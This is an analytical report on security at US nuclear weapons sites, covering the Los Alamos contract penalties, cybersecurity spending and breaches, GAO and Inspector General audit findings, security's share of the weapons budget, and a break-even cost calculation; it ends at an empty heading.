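DOE announced in 2003, after failures in the university's business practices, that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition, so the 2004 shutdown did not cause the change of operator, although it cannot have helped the university's case. In December 2005 the university won the contract as part of a consortium with the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms. The Los Angeles Times article *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* reports that the consortium beat a team from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. The consortium's company, Los Alamos National Security, took over on 1 June 2006.

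The contract put far more money at risk. NNSA had invited bids with a maximum annual fee of $53.4m to $79.7m, 70% of it dependent on performance. The performance-based part was therefore $37m to $56m a year, roughly four to six times the $8.7m that the university could have earned in total for FY2004. The company could also earn extra contract years with a performance score of 85%, whereas Sandia's operator needed 90%. GAO wanted to require 90% at every laboratory. NNSA replied that its process was stricter than GAO thought, because a company that reached the required score still had to meet further criteria, and only the administrator could grant the extra year.

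Eight weeks after the handover, a subcontractor's 22-year-old employee, hired to archive classified records, took some of them home. Police found them that October while raiding a methamphetamine laboratory in a private house. Fox News (2007) reported that they recovered more than 1,000 pages of classified documents and several computer storage devices. She pleaded guilty in May 2007. The libraries of disks did not stop her because her job gave her access to the files and she could copy them to a USB stick.

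In July 2007 NNSA proposed a $3m penalty against the university, the largest DOE had ever assessed, and $300,000 against the new company. According to the magazine Diverse, the university's penalty was larger because investigators found that the weaknesses dated from its time in charge, though they also faulted the new managers for not correcting them. The Energy Secretary also issued a compliance order requiring the new company to correct its handling of classified information.

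The university settled for $2.8m in December, almost exactly what it had earned in fees in all of FY2004. According to the student newspaper Daily Nexus, the university said it would pay from its income from managing the laboratory, so DOE was in effect taking back part of its own payments. In February 2007 NNSA also cited the university for safety failures that had exposed workers to radiation. NNSA said it would have fined the university $1.1m, but the university had been legally exempt from such fines at the time (NNSA 2007).

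### Did security get better?

The most encouraging figure is that reported security incidents at Los Alamos fell from 18 in 2005 to four in 2007. Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008) notes that GAO wanted more data before calling this a trend. The number of reports is also a poor measure of security, because it depends on how safe staff feel making them. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that DOE had once encouraged people to report violations, but after the count "shot up", officials "started coming after us."

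GAO's later reviews of the laboratory were lukewarm. In June 2008, two years into the new contract, it concluded that Los Alamos still needed long-term strategies to improve security. In 2009, nine years after the hard drives went missing, its recommendations for the classified computer network were still basic. GAO recommended that the laboratory mark files with their classification level and keep an inventory of them, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009). It also recommended a plan for maintaining and paying for improvements in computer security.

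In July 2015 NNSA issued Los Alamos National Security, the company running the laboratory, a final notice of violation for several further breaches of the rules on classified information. The larger fee had not prevented them. The annual fees are also a poor measure of security on their own, because they cover the whole laboratory. For FY2014 the company received only about a tenth of its possible fee, but mainly because a drum of waste packed at Los Alamos had burst in an underground repository. In 2018 the company was replaced by Triad National Security, another consortium that includes the University of California.

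### Do penalties make people careful or silent?

Supporters of penalties can point to how little happened without them. Rudman's panel had described the weaknesses at Los Alamos a year before the hard drives vanished, and Rudman complained in June 2000 that DOE had paid too little attention to the report. Encryption orders followed within days of the scandal. After the 2004 fee cut, a university spokesman said "We got walloped and unfortunately we deserved it", according to Government Executive's *Nuclear agency withholds more than $5 million from Los Alamos operator* (2005). He added that the university had corrected the problem so that it would not happen again, but police found classified documents from the laboratory 21 months later.

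The opposing case is that fear leads people to hide mistakes. One official suspected that whoever had the hard drives was too frightened to come forward, and so dropped them behind the copier. In 2004 Betty Gunther, a union official with 22 years at the laboratory, said that people did not report missing items because they feared their managers and the press. Baker and Hamilton wanted DOE to abandon its "zero tolerance" policy on security lapses, warning that once staff feared prison for an error, nobody would volunteer information about one. An employee suggested to them that DOE could learn the truth about the drives by offering an amnesty with a modest administrative punishment.

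Most of this is testimony from people who disliked the crackdown, and no one has measured how many losses went unreported. The documented cover-ups are harder to dismiss. Employees falsified the 2004 disk records after four years of tightening discipline. In June 2005, after the shutdown, a worker who had inhaled acid fumes did not tell managers for seven weeks, despite being hospitalized.

The two arguments are partly about different people. A fee cut falls on the company and gives its executives a reason to pay for vaults and encryption, while suspensions and prosecutions fall on the staff who know what has gone missing. In March 2004 Los Alamos found that someone had destroyed a classified disk without the proper paperwork, and staff reported it correctly. Laboratory officials told GAO that the July case was different because employees had tried to hide the loss. Managers could have punished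 concealment and treated prompt reports leniently. Instead Nanos shut down the whole laboratory, stopping the work of thousands of people who had neither lost a disk nor hidden anything.

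## What does cybersecurity spending buy, and what have breaches shown?

Los Alamos moved secret data from disks onto networks, which left fewer disks to lose but made protecting the networks more important. NNSA wants to spend 26% more on cybersecurity in FY2027. Hackers have repeatedly broken into DOE's unclassified networks, including some of NNSA's. Officials have not disclosed any theft of classified weapons data by an outside hacker, and the known classified losses came from people who already had access.

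### The layers of defence

NNSA's oldest layer of cybersecurity is keeping classified work on separate networks, so that an employee who opens a malicious email on an office computer does not expose warhead designs. The Enterprise Secure Network carries Secret/Restricted Data, such as weapon designs. Each site has its own installation, which uses the same hardware and software as the others and connects to them through common infrastructure. Another network handles secrets that are not Restricted Data and connects to SIPRNET, the Pentagon's secret network.

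Keeping classified networks separate from unclassified ones protects them less as they link more sites and users. People can also move data from one to the other, as Wen Ho Lee did in the 1990s.

Cybersecurity spending also pays for monitoring. NNSA's Cybersecurity Operations Center is staffed around the clock to watch classified and unclassified networks and respond to attacks in near real time. It also serves other parts of DOE and shares warnings with a department-wide coordination centre. Each laboratory and plant has its own cybersecurity team for local systems, including the controls of factory machines and buildings.

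NNSA checks these defences with penetration tests and with exercises in which red teams attack and blue teams defend, much like the mock assaults that test the guards.

NNSA is now moving from this model, often called defence in depth, towards "zero trust". Under the older model, a user who gets past the outer defences can often reach much of what lies behind them. A zero-trust network checks the user's identity, the condition of the device and the user's need for the file each time someone requests access. An intruder with one stolen password should therefore reach much less. NNSA is paying for stronger logins, software that monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour, and a system that combines security data from all the sites. It plans to search that data with machine learning.

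Zero trust offers less protection against employees who steal files they are allowed to see. Monitoring might reveal that an employee is copying far more than usual, but each request is authorized, so the network would normally grant it.

### Where the money goes

NNSA's cybersecurity budget has two parts. Site Infrastructure pays for the teams at the laboratories and plants, and Enterprise Operations pays for the operations centre, testing, training, policy and tools that all the sites share.

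| Part | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change, FY2026 to FY2027 | Plan for FY2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site Infrastructure | 149.5 | 150.3 | 203.3 | +35.3% | 240.5 |
| Enterprise Operations | 181.5 | 206.3 | 246.3 | +19.4% | 266.6 |
| Total | 331.1 | 356.6 | 449.6 | +26.1% | 507.1 |

About 86% of the site money pays for staff and the rest pays for systems. If that split holds, the FY2026 budget includes about $129m for site staff, and the FY2027 request would raise that to about $175m. Assuming each worker costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overhead, the extra $46m would pay for about 180 more people, though pay rises would use up some of it.

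NNSA says the 26% increase is for more staff at the sites, better tools, zero trust, and meeting federal cybersecurity standards, but it does not say how much goes to each. Part of the increase probably makes up for the year before, when the site budget rose by only 0.5%, less than inflation. NNSA plans much slower growth after FY2027, about 3% a year. Congress may not fund the increase, since the House bill would give Weapons Activities 20% less than the request.

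NNSA's separate information technology budget also pays for some security work. NNSA wants to raise that budget by 46.5%, to $485.4m, and some of the money would replace high-risk classified systems with known vulnerabilities. DOE's site tables combine the cybersecurity and information technology budgets, and the combined funding would grow fastest where production is expanding. It would rise by 40% at Los Alamos and 49% at Kansas City, but by 12% at Livermore.

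### Funding since 1999

Cybersecurity had little money of its own when the espionage scandal broke. Rudman's panel found that foreign nationals from "sensitive" countries could dial in to laboratory networks unmonitored, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Report berates DOE lab security*. Officials were still finding classified information on unclassified networks after DOE drew up a plan in July 1998 to correct the problem, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds*. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who follows government secrecy, told Nextgov/FCW that security was often "failure-driven instead of threat-driven".

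His description fits what happened next, except that even the failure did not raise spending for long. When Congress created a separate security budget for the weapons sites in FY2001, cybersecurity was one line in it, alongside the guards, and received $28.8m, less than the year before. By the late 2000s NNSA was budgeting for cybersecurity separately from Defense Nuclear Security, and it later put cybersecurity and information technology together under its chief information officer. The combined line rose from about $300m in FY2020 to $598.4m in FY2025.

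Cybersecurity spending at the weapons sites has nearly tripled in real terms since FY2001, when it was about $54m in 2026 dollars. It has also risen from 7% to about 11% of the sites' combined spending on guards, barriers and networks. These comparisons use only the Site Infrastructure part of the FY2026 cybersecurity budget, which is fairer because the FY2001 figure covered only the weapons sites. The whole FY2026 cybersecurity budget is more than six times the FY2001 amount in real terms.

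### Breaches of unclassified networks

In April 2011 attackers sent about 530 employees of Oak Ridge National Laboratory an email that seemed to come from the personnel department. Fifty-seven clicked a link in it that exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer, and the attackers copied a few megabytes of data before the laboratory disconnected itself from the internet. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington state, did the same after another attack that July. Both are civilian laboratories, though both do some classified work. The main known harm was that thousands of researchers went days without email or the web because the laboratories had disconnected to stop the theft.

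In July 2013 hackers stole the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 104,000 people, including current and former employees, from a DOE personnel database. They got in through outdated software with known flaws. DOE's Inspector General put the cost at about $3.7m, mostly for credit monitoring and lost working time, and blamed unclear responsibility and a lack of urgency. That figure excludes the harm that is hardest to price, which is that a foreign intelligence service could use the records to work out whom to approach.

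In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to network management software made by SolarWinds, a trusted supplier. The US government later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed the update. DOE found the code on its business networks and said that it had not affected national security functions, including NNSA's. Journalists reported at the time that investigators had seen suspicious activity at Sandia, Los Alamos and the NNSA office that runs the convoys. DOE has not published a list of what the hackers took, if anything.

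In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to run their own code remotely on victims' servers. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been using such flaws since as early as 7 July, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 2*. The attack reached DOE on 18 July. The department said it had affected "a very small number of systems", including some of NNSA's, and that all of them were being restored, as reported in *Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability impacts U.S. nuclear agency systems* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quoted an unnamed source who knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. This statement, made within a week of the attack, does not establish that nothing was lost.

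DOE credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service for limiting the damage, because the flaw affected servers that customers ran themselves. Cloud systems can also be breached. Hackers entered the Air Force's cloud system in early 2026 but did not affect critical or classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The article also mentions intrusions into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database, but none at DOE or NNSA.

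Only the 2013 theft depended on a flaw that DOE could have fixed in time by updating its software. In 2011 and 2025 the attackers used flaws before most customers had a fix, and in 2020 the update itself carried the malicious code, so customers who updated promptly installed it first. Faster patching would still help, because less skilled attackers rely on old flaws. Against the most capable states, detecting intruders quickly and limiting what they can reach matter more, which is the argument for zero trust.

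### Classified losses

In the proven losses of classified data, neither Wen Ho Lee nor the Los Alamos archivist whose files turned up in the 2006 drug raid had to break into a network.

A case at the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, part of the Nevada site, also started inside the lab. In September 2025, the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) informed the contractor of an investigation into the processing of classified information on unapproved computer systems. The penalty NNSA proposed against the company in October 2026 seems to have resulted from that investigation. Nobody has shown that an outsider saw the information. But classified information on an unapproved system lacks the protection of the separate networks, so any hacker who gets into that system can reach it.

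The public record is probably incomplete, because the government has good reasons to keep a breach of a classified network secret and theft by copying can go unnoticed. The lack of disclosed cases is therefore weak evidence that the classified networks are secure, though separation makes them much harder to attack than the systems in the cases above.

### What GAO found in 2022

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked NNSA and its seven site contractors against six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibilities, writing a strategy and monitoring risks continuously. The auditors looked at three kinds of technology:

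- **Ordinary computing**, including the systems used to design weapons. NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices, and the contractors three.
- **Operational technology**, meaning the computers that control factory machines and buildings. NNSA had fully adopted none.
- **Computing inside weapons or in contact with them.** NNSA had adopted most of the practices but had no strategy for the particular threats to it.

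The contractors were also supposed to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts required it. Subcontractors hold sensitive information on networks that NNSA does not run, so a thief might find them easier to attack than a laboratory.

NNSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, but GAO reported that NNSA had not fully carried out any of them as of May 2023. The agency has since completed three by working out what it needed to protect operational technology, writing a strategy for computing in weapons, and adding subcontractor oversight to the guidance it uses to grade contractors.

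Most of the rest depended on one document, NNSA's basic cybersecurity directive, which dates from July 2017. GAO wanted NNSA to update it promptly and then review it every three years. NNSA promised the new version for April 2023, then October 2023, then the end of December 2024, explaining that revising and approving it was more complicated than expected.

### What the Inspector General finds each year

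The law also requires an annual evaluation of DOE's unclassified cybersecurity. For FY2024, inspectors tested systems at 29 DOE locations, including some of NNSA's, which they did not name for security reasons. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) reports that DOE had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations. Inspectors made 79 new ones, and 120 were open at the end of the year.

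The FY2022 evaluation contained 73 recommendations, 35 of them new and 38 left over, according to FCW's *Energy Department's cybersecurity program features critical weaknesses, report says* (2023). The rise to 123 in FY2024 does not prove that security got worse, since inspectors do not test the same sites and controls every year. For FY2025 they issued 33 findings, 13 of them repeats, and 73 recommendations, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026). The FY2025 total leaves out recommendations that the office tracks in other reports, so it is not directly comparable with the FY2024 total.

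Six of the 29 locations also received scores from 1 to 5 on each of 37 measures. The government treats a score of 4 as effective. The scores vary a great deal from one measure to another:

| Measure | Sites scoring 4 or 5, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Strong logins for administrators | 5 |
| Strong logins for ordinary users | 4 |
| Complete inventory of systems | 4 |
| Security of outside suppliers' products | 3 |
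| Finding and fixing software flaws | 2 |
| Screening people before giving them access | 1 |
| Limiting and checking administrators' powers | 0 |
| Keeping out counterfeit components | 0 |
| Preventing the theft of data from the network | 0 |

The sites are good at verifying who logs in but poor at limiting what those users can do afterwards. A zero-trust programme requires both, and the weak limits would matter most against a spy on the staff or an intruder using an employee's account. Three of the six sites got the lowest possible score for supplier security, more than three years after the SolarWinds breach.

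Some of the faults were very basic. At one location, 58 of 62 workstations ran unsupported software with serious flaws. At one site, printers and similar devices still used factory-set passwords, and anyone on the network could open folders of sensitive information without logging in. Another site was running a system it had last authorised in 2014. It began to renew the authorisation in FY2017 but stopped, partly because it planned to retire the system, and then kept using it.

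At a third site, inspectors found over 510 flaws on the 15 servers they tested in FY2023 and 660 on the 18 they tested a year later. The number of flaws per server hardly changed (34 and 37), but the share of servers affected rose from 67% to 94%.

These results cover only unclassified systems, and many of the sites do no weapons work, so a bad score may come from a civilian laboratory. Inspectors also check whether sites follow federal rules, and a site that breaks a rule isn't necessarily easy to steal data from.

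### Too little money or weak management?

In the FY2024 evaluation, one site said it lacked the funds to meet all cybersecurity requirements, and another said competing priorities had kept it from measuring how well its data breach plan worked. Four of the six scored sites had not fully moved to the 2020 federal security standard. Of their 101 systems, 82 still followed the older version, which the government had withdrawn in September 2021. Officials at those sites cited limited resources and said they had chosen to fix other weaknesses first.

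Money matters more than it appears from a list of faults, because most of the site budget pays for people. A team that is too small will patch slowly, skip reviews and let documents go out of date, and an inspector will record all of this as poor process.

However, most of the causes that auditors identified would have cost little to remove. At one location, two organisations each thought the other was responsible for fixing flaws on the workstations, so neither did. Four sites had no routine for reviewing their firewall rules, and one of them had 66 rules that let in more traffic than necessary. At another location, 13 of 25 sampled administrators had missed their yearly training but kept their accounts, because the cybersecurity team had no authority to disable them. Three sites asked the inspectors not to retest old faults that year because the sites had not finished fixing them.

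Weak planning was sometimes the reason for funding shortages. GAO found in 2022 that NNSA had not fully adopted the six practices for operational technology, partly because it had not yet worked out what resources it needed. Officials told GAO that they had no overall plan for it, according to HSToday. An agency needs an estimate of its needs to make a convincing case to Congress for funding. In February 2024, NNSA finished working out what resources it needed, and operational technology is now among the priorities in its FY2027 request.

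DOE's use of contractors makes both problems harder to fix, because a new federal rule generally binds a laboratory only after it is added to the laboratory's contract. In May 2026 auditors from the accounting firm KPMG found that some contracts were out of date, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). They also found that the department had no complete inventory of its information systems and needed to do more to check the data its offices reported. DOE agreed with all 11 recommendations.

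On this evidence, weak management explains more of the findings than underfunding does. The evidence is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, since auditors can spot a missing procedure more easily than a missing employee, and nobody has published a comparison of well-funded and poorly funded sites. The FY2027 increase would help with the staff shortage at the sites but would do less for federal oversight, which NNSA pays for from another account. NNSA's total federal workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between late 2024 and early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*, so fewer officials are left to check how the contractors spend the money.

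## Has security taken a growing share of the weapons budget?

Security's share of NNSA's Weapons Activities account grew after 2001 but has since fallen back. Guards, barriers, clearances and cybersecurity together made up about 8% of the account in FY2001, 12% in FY2006 and 8% again in FY2026. NNSA's FY2027 request would lower the share to 6.4%. Security spending is still rising, but the rest of the weapons budget is rising much faster.

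### The series since FY2000

DOE treated cybersecurity and physical security as one programme until FY2007, so the table combines them for every year. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The last two columns are in 2026 dollars, converted using rounded consumer prices and an assumed 3% inflation for 2027.

| Fiscal year | Security | Weapons Activities | Share | Security, 2026 dollars | Weapons Activities, 2026 dollars |
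|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 393.8 | 4,427 | 8.9% | 760 | 8,500 |
| 2001 | 394.7 | 5,016 | 7.9% | 740 | 9,400 |
| 2002 | 554.4 | uncertain | about 10% | 1,020 | uncertain |
| 2003 | 558.2 | 5,961 | 9.4% | 1,010 | 10,800 |
| 2004 | 582.5 | 6,234 | 9.3% | 1,020 | 11,000 |
| 2005 | 721.9 | 6,626 | 10.9% | 1,230 | 11,300 |
| 2006 | 765.8 | 6,370 | 12.0% | 1,260 | 10,500 |
| 2007 request | 721.4 | 6,408 | 11.3% | 1,160 | 10,300 |
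| 2025 | 1,415.2 | 19,293 | 7.3% | 1,460 | 19,900 |
| 2026 | 1,602.0 | 20,378 | 7.9% | 1,602 | 20,378 |
| 2027 request | 1,755.4 | 27,441 | 6.4% | 1,700 | 26,600 |

The security figures for FY2002 to FY2007 come from Department of Energy budget documents. The FY2002 figure is from *Facilities and Infrastructure Recapitalization Program*, a budget chapter that also covers security. The FY2003 and FY2004 figures are from the *FY 2005 Congressional Budget Request* (2004), and the FY2005 to FY2007 figures are from the *FY 2007 Congressional Budget* (2006).

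Some of the Weapons Activities totals are less certain. The FY2000 total is the amount Congress appropriated, but the Department of Energy's *Budget by Appropriation* (2000) also restates it as $4,321m to match later accounts, which would make security's share 9.1%. The FY2001 total is the sum of the administration's original request ($4,594m), its later addition for security ($46m) and the extra money from Congress ($376m). For FY2002, the Acronym Institute, an arms-control group, lists a request of $5,300m. If the final amount lay between that request and the FY2003 total, security's share was between 9.3% and 10.5%.

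Several changes in the accounts also affect the comparison:

- **FY2001:** Congress began to fund security directly. The FY2000 figure is DOE's reconstruction of what the sites had been charging to overhead.
- **Early 2000s:** Another DOE office paid for the background investigations behind security clearances, so the figures for these years are slightly too low.
- **FY2005:** From this year on, the figures leave out what outside customers paid towards security. Leaving it out of FY2003 and FY2004 as well would lower their shares to 8.9%.
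- **After FY2007:** NNSA's nuclear emergency teams, which took about 2% of Weapons Activities in the FY2007 request, moved to the nonproliferation account.
- **FY2026:** About $99m of security spending at Savannah River seems to have moved into NNSA's budget from DOE's cleanup programme.

The table omits FY2008 to FY2024, so it doesn't show exactly when the share peaked. The share may have been higher in FY2008 than in FY2006. Physical security alone cost $728.0m in FY2008, 11% of the $6,536m that DOE had planned for Weapons Activities, and cybersecurity would add to that.

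### How much depends on the definition

NNSA's current budget supports several answers to the question of how much of the weapons budget goes to security.

| What counts as security | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2031 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Security alone | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| With cybersecurity | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| With cybersecurity and convoys | 9.2% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

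The long-run trend also depends on the definition of security. The share of Weapons Activities spent on physical security, without cybersecurity, fell from 7.3% in FY2001 to 6.1% in FY2026. With cybersecurity, the share was 7.9% in both years. With convoys as well, it was 10.2% in FY2001, 15.3% in FY2006 and 10.1% in FY2026.

Counting cybersecurity makes sense because it protects the same secrets as vaults and clearances, and more of those secrets are now on networks. The case for counting convoys is weaker because that account also pays for ordinary freight. NNSA's "Information Technology and Cybersecurity" budget line overstates cybersecurity spending because it also covers routine computing. Adding that whole line to Defense Nuclear Security would give 9.5% of the weapons budget for FY2026.

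Security figures for the whole department can be even more misleading. In February 2003 the Department of Energy (2003) announced a security request of $1.2bn for FY2004, equal to nearly 20% of that year's Weapons Activities budget. Only $586m of it was for NNSA's weapons sites. The rest was for cleanup sites ($357m), security across the department ($238m) and the science laboratories ($48m). Rudman's panel cited a similarly broad figure of $800m for 1999, which would be 18% of Weapons Activities.

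The 2025 tax law provided a one-off $3,885m, none of it for security, and NNSA expected to commit most of it in FY2026. Including this money in the FY2026 total lowers that year's share for Defense Nuclear Security alone from 6.1% to 5.1%, which makes the fall to 4.8% in FY2027 much smaller. The higher total better reflects how much NNSA is spending on weapons now, but the total without the one-off money is better for judging the trend in annual appropriations.

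### Why the share rose in FY2026 and would fall in FY2027

The rise from 5.6% to 6.1% between FY2025 and FY2026 probably came from the change at Savannah River. Without the $99m that seems to have moved from the cleanup account, Defense Nuclear Security would have been 5.6% of Weapons Activities in both years. If the $54m for construction at Y-12 in FY2025 were also excluded, the share would have risen slightly, from 5.3% to 5.6%.

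The fall in FY2027 has a different cause. NNSA requested $7,063m more for Weapons Activities, a 35% increase, but less than 1% of that increase, $60m, would go to Defense Nuclear Security, which covers guards, barriers and clearances. Production, infrastructure and weapons research would receive 87%. To keep Defense Nuclear Security at its FY2026 share, NNSA would have had to request about $1,677m for it, $371m more than it did.

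This does not necessarily mean weaker protection. Much of the new money is for buildings and equipment. A factory under construction holds no plutonium or uranium, so the extra guards would come when it opened. The Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12, for example, is not due for completion until 2032, after the period covered by NNSA's current plan.

The plan increases Defense Nuclear Security by exactly 2.0% every year from FY2028 to FY2031 and Weapons Activities by almost the same percentage. Security's share stays at 4.8% because of how NNSA calculated the figures, so the plan gives little indication of future security needs. A 2% increase would be a cut in real terms if inflation were higher. Congress may also change the starting point. Under the House committee's $22.07bn for Weapons Activities, the share would be 5.9% if Defense Nuclear Security got its full request and 5.6% if it stayed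 at the FY2026 amount.

The weapons budget began growing before FY2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2020) compares it with the government's 2010 projections. Funding fell below those projections early in the decade, after the Budget Control Act limited federal spending, but NNSA's requests exceeded them from FY2017. The FY2018 request for Weapons Activities was $1bn above the previous year's appropriation. Weapons Activities tripled from $6.4bn in the FY2007 request to $19.3bn in FY2025, while physical security spending rose by only about half between FY2008 and FY2025, before adjusting for inflation.

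### Did spending jump after scandals and then sink?

DOE normally sends its budget request to Congress in February, about eight months before the fiscal year begins, and starts preparing it earlier. A scandal therefore takes a year or more to affect the budget unless Congress passes a supplemental appropriation. The table shows how security funding changed in the first budget that could fully reflect each event.

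| Event | First budget | Change from the year before, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Spy scandal, March 1999 | FY2001 | −3% |
| Terrorist attacks, September 2001 | FY2002 | +38% |
| Tougher threat standard, May 2003 | FY2005 | +26% |
| Los Alamos shutdown, July 2004, and tougher threat standard, October 2004 | FY2006 | +3% |
| Break-in at Y-12, July 2012 | FY2014 | +2% (physical security only) |

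The two large increases followed the 2001 attacks and the 2003 decision to prepare for a stronger attacker. Guards and cybersecurity accounted for about 90% of the FY2002 increase. Spending on guards rose from $210.8m to $297.5m, and spending on cybersecurity tripled to $88.0m. The Department of Energy says some of the cybersecurity money came from a supplemental appropriation for immediate precautions after the attacks, though the department had asked to double the budget before they happened.

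Neither the spy scandal nor the Y-12 break-in had a comparable effect on this budget, though DOE's separate counterintelligence funding grew quickly after the scandal. The effect of the 2004 shutdown is harder to judge because DOE toughened its threat standard again three months later, and FY2006 spending could reflect both.

The administration tried to cut the security budget almost immediately. Its FY2003 request, prepared in the months after the attacks, was $510.0m, 8% less than the FY2002 total, which included emergency money. It proposed cuts of 7% for guards and 25% for cybersecurity. Congress appropriated $526.3m and, after some general reductions, added $47m in a supplemental appropriation, which brought the final total slightly above that of FY2002. The supplemental gave Weapons Activities $67m in all, and the other $20m went to the convoys.

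The Department of Energy (DOE) expected security spending to drop again after FY2005. It requested $707.0m for that year, $124.5m more than in FY2004, mostly to meet the 2003 threat standard. It planned to cut this to $607.1m in FY2006, which suggests that it regarded much of the increase as temporary. Instead, FY2006 spending was $765.8m, about a third above the plan after allowing for customers' payments. The most likely reason is the October 2004 threat standard, which came after DOE had published the plan.

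The decline came later. These are the figures for physical security alone, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Budget | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 365.8 | 690 |
| 2002 | 466.4 | 860 |
| 2008 | 728.0 | 1,130 |
| 2012 | 680.3 | 990 |
| 2013 | 643.3 | 920 |
| 2014 | 665.0 | 930 |
| 2025 | 1,084.1 | 1,120 |
| 2026 | 1,245.4 | 1,245 |

Physical security spending rose by about 64% in real terms from FY2001 to FY2008, then fell by nearly a fifth by FY2013. By then DOE had lowered its threat standard twice, and NNSA was looking for guard posts to cut. DOE's security budget had also risen and then fallen after the terrorism fears of the 1980s. Spending has therefore surged and then declined after fears of armed attack, but not after scandals over lost or stolen secrets.

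Physical security spending grew by about 1.7% a year after inflation from FY2014 to FY2025, a recovery that does not follow a single event. Without the Savannah River money, spending in FY2026 was about $1,146m, almost the same in real terms as the narrower of two figures for FY2008. GAO's broader FY2008 figure of $862m equals about $1,340m in 2026 dollars, which would put current spending below the earlier level. Both measures show growth of around 60% between FY2001 and FY2008.

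### The laboratories have not shared in the growth

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia accounted for 57% of physical security spending in FY2001 and 28% in FY2026. They received $208.1m in FY2001, according to the Department of Energy, which is about $390m in 2026 dollars. In FY2026 they received $352.1m, or $396.5m with the money NNSA expected to recover from their outside customers. After inflation, their security spending is roughly what it was 25 years ago, although Sandia and Livermore no longer have Category I material to guard.

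Spending at the production plants and the Nevada site roughly doubled over the same period, from about $295m to $613m in 2026 dollars, even without the money that seems to have moved to NNSA's budget at Savannah River. These sites include Y-12 and Pantex, which still hold Category I material. Another $181m of the FY2026 budget is not assigned to any of the eight main sites.

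## Is the protection worth what it costs?

The protection is probably worth its cost if a stolen weapon or stolen plutonium could do about $1tn of damage. The $1.6bn a year that NNSA spends on physical security and cybersecurity would then pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by 0.16 percentage points. Nobody has shown publicly that it does. Thefts on that scale are too rare for anyone to measure how spending affects them, the government classifies the results of its security tests, and reviewers have repeatedly found that the tests made the guards look better than they were.

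### What would count as good value?

The simplest measure of protection is compliance. An inspector can check whether a site has the locks, patrols and training records that DOE requires. But a site can follow every rule and still fail to stop a capable attacker if the rules are badly chosen, and it can waste money on rules that add no protection.

Mock attacks come closer to measuring the protection the money is meant to buy. But their results are only as reliable as the assumptions about the attacker, which DOE has changed repeatedly, and the honesty of the exercise.

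The most useful measure would be risk reduced per dollar, because NNSA could use it to choose between a guard post, a better camera and faster software repairs. Calculating it requires estimates of how likely an attack is and how much each option lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. NNSA cannot get those estimates from the historical record. If the true chance of a catastrophic theft were 0.16% a year, the sites would have a 96% chance of getting through 25 years without one, so a clean record since 2001 is almost no evidence of good protection. Ruling out a yearly chance that high with 95% confidence would take about 1,870 years without such a theft.

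DOE's classified risk ratings estimate how a site would fare in an attack, but not how likely an attack is.

### A break-even calculation

Even without those probabilities, one can ask how much good the spending would have to do to justify its cost. The yearly cost is the $1,602m that NNSA received for physical security and cybersecurity in FY2026.

- Required cut in the yearly chance = yearly cost ÷ loss avoided
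- $1.6bn ÷ $1,000bn = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points

Security would meet this test if, for example, it lowered the chance from 0.20% to 0.04% a year. The $1tn is an assumption, standing for a nuclear explosion in a US city. The answer changes a great deal with the size of the loss:

| Assumed loss | Required cut in the yearly chance | Same as preventing one such loss every |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 16 points | 6 years |
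| $40bn | 4 points | 25 years |
| $100bn | 1.6 points | 63 years |
| $1tn | 0.16 points | 625 years |
| $10tn | 0.016 points | 6,250 years |

The $40bn row roughly represents sabotage that spreads plutonium without a nuclear explosion. According to Nazzaro, DOE told a member of Congress in 2002 that a worst-case release at one NNSA site could contaminate several hundred square miles and eventually cause thousands of cancer deaths. Three thousand deaths, valued at $13m each, come to $39bn, and cleanup would add to that. It seems unlikely that the guards prevent one such attack every 25 years, so the case for the current budget depends mostly on the danger of a nuclear explosion.

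The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Other losses.** Much of the money protects secrets, and a stolen warhead design has no agreed price. Cybersecurity also does little to stop an armed raid.
- **Other costs.** Adding the convoys raises the bill to $2,051m and the required cut to 0.21 points. Staff time spent on security procedures would raise it further.
- **Attackers who go elsewhere.** Thieves put off by the defences at Pantex might try a less protected store in another country, so the world may gain less than the US sites do.
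- **The next dollar.** The calculation judges the whole budget at once, but officials mostly decide on small changes to it.

The last omission matters most in practice. One extra guard post costs about $1.5m a year and would be worth the money if it cut the yearly chance of a $1tn loss by one in 667,000. No exercise could detect an effect that small. With a loss that large, almost any extra post seems worthwhile, so NNSA cannot use the method to decide when to stop adding posts.

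### Did contractors weigh costs against risks?

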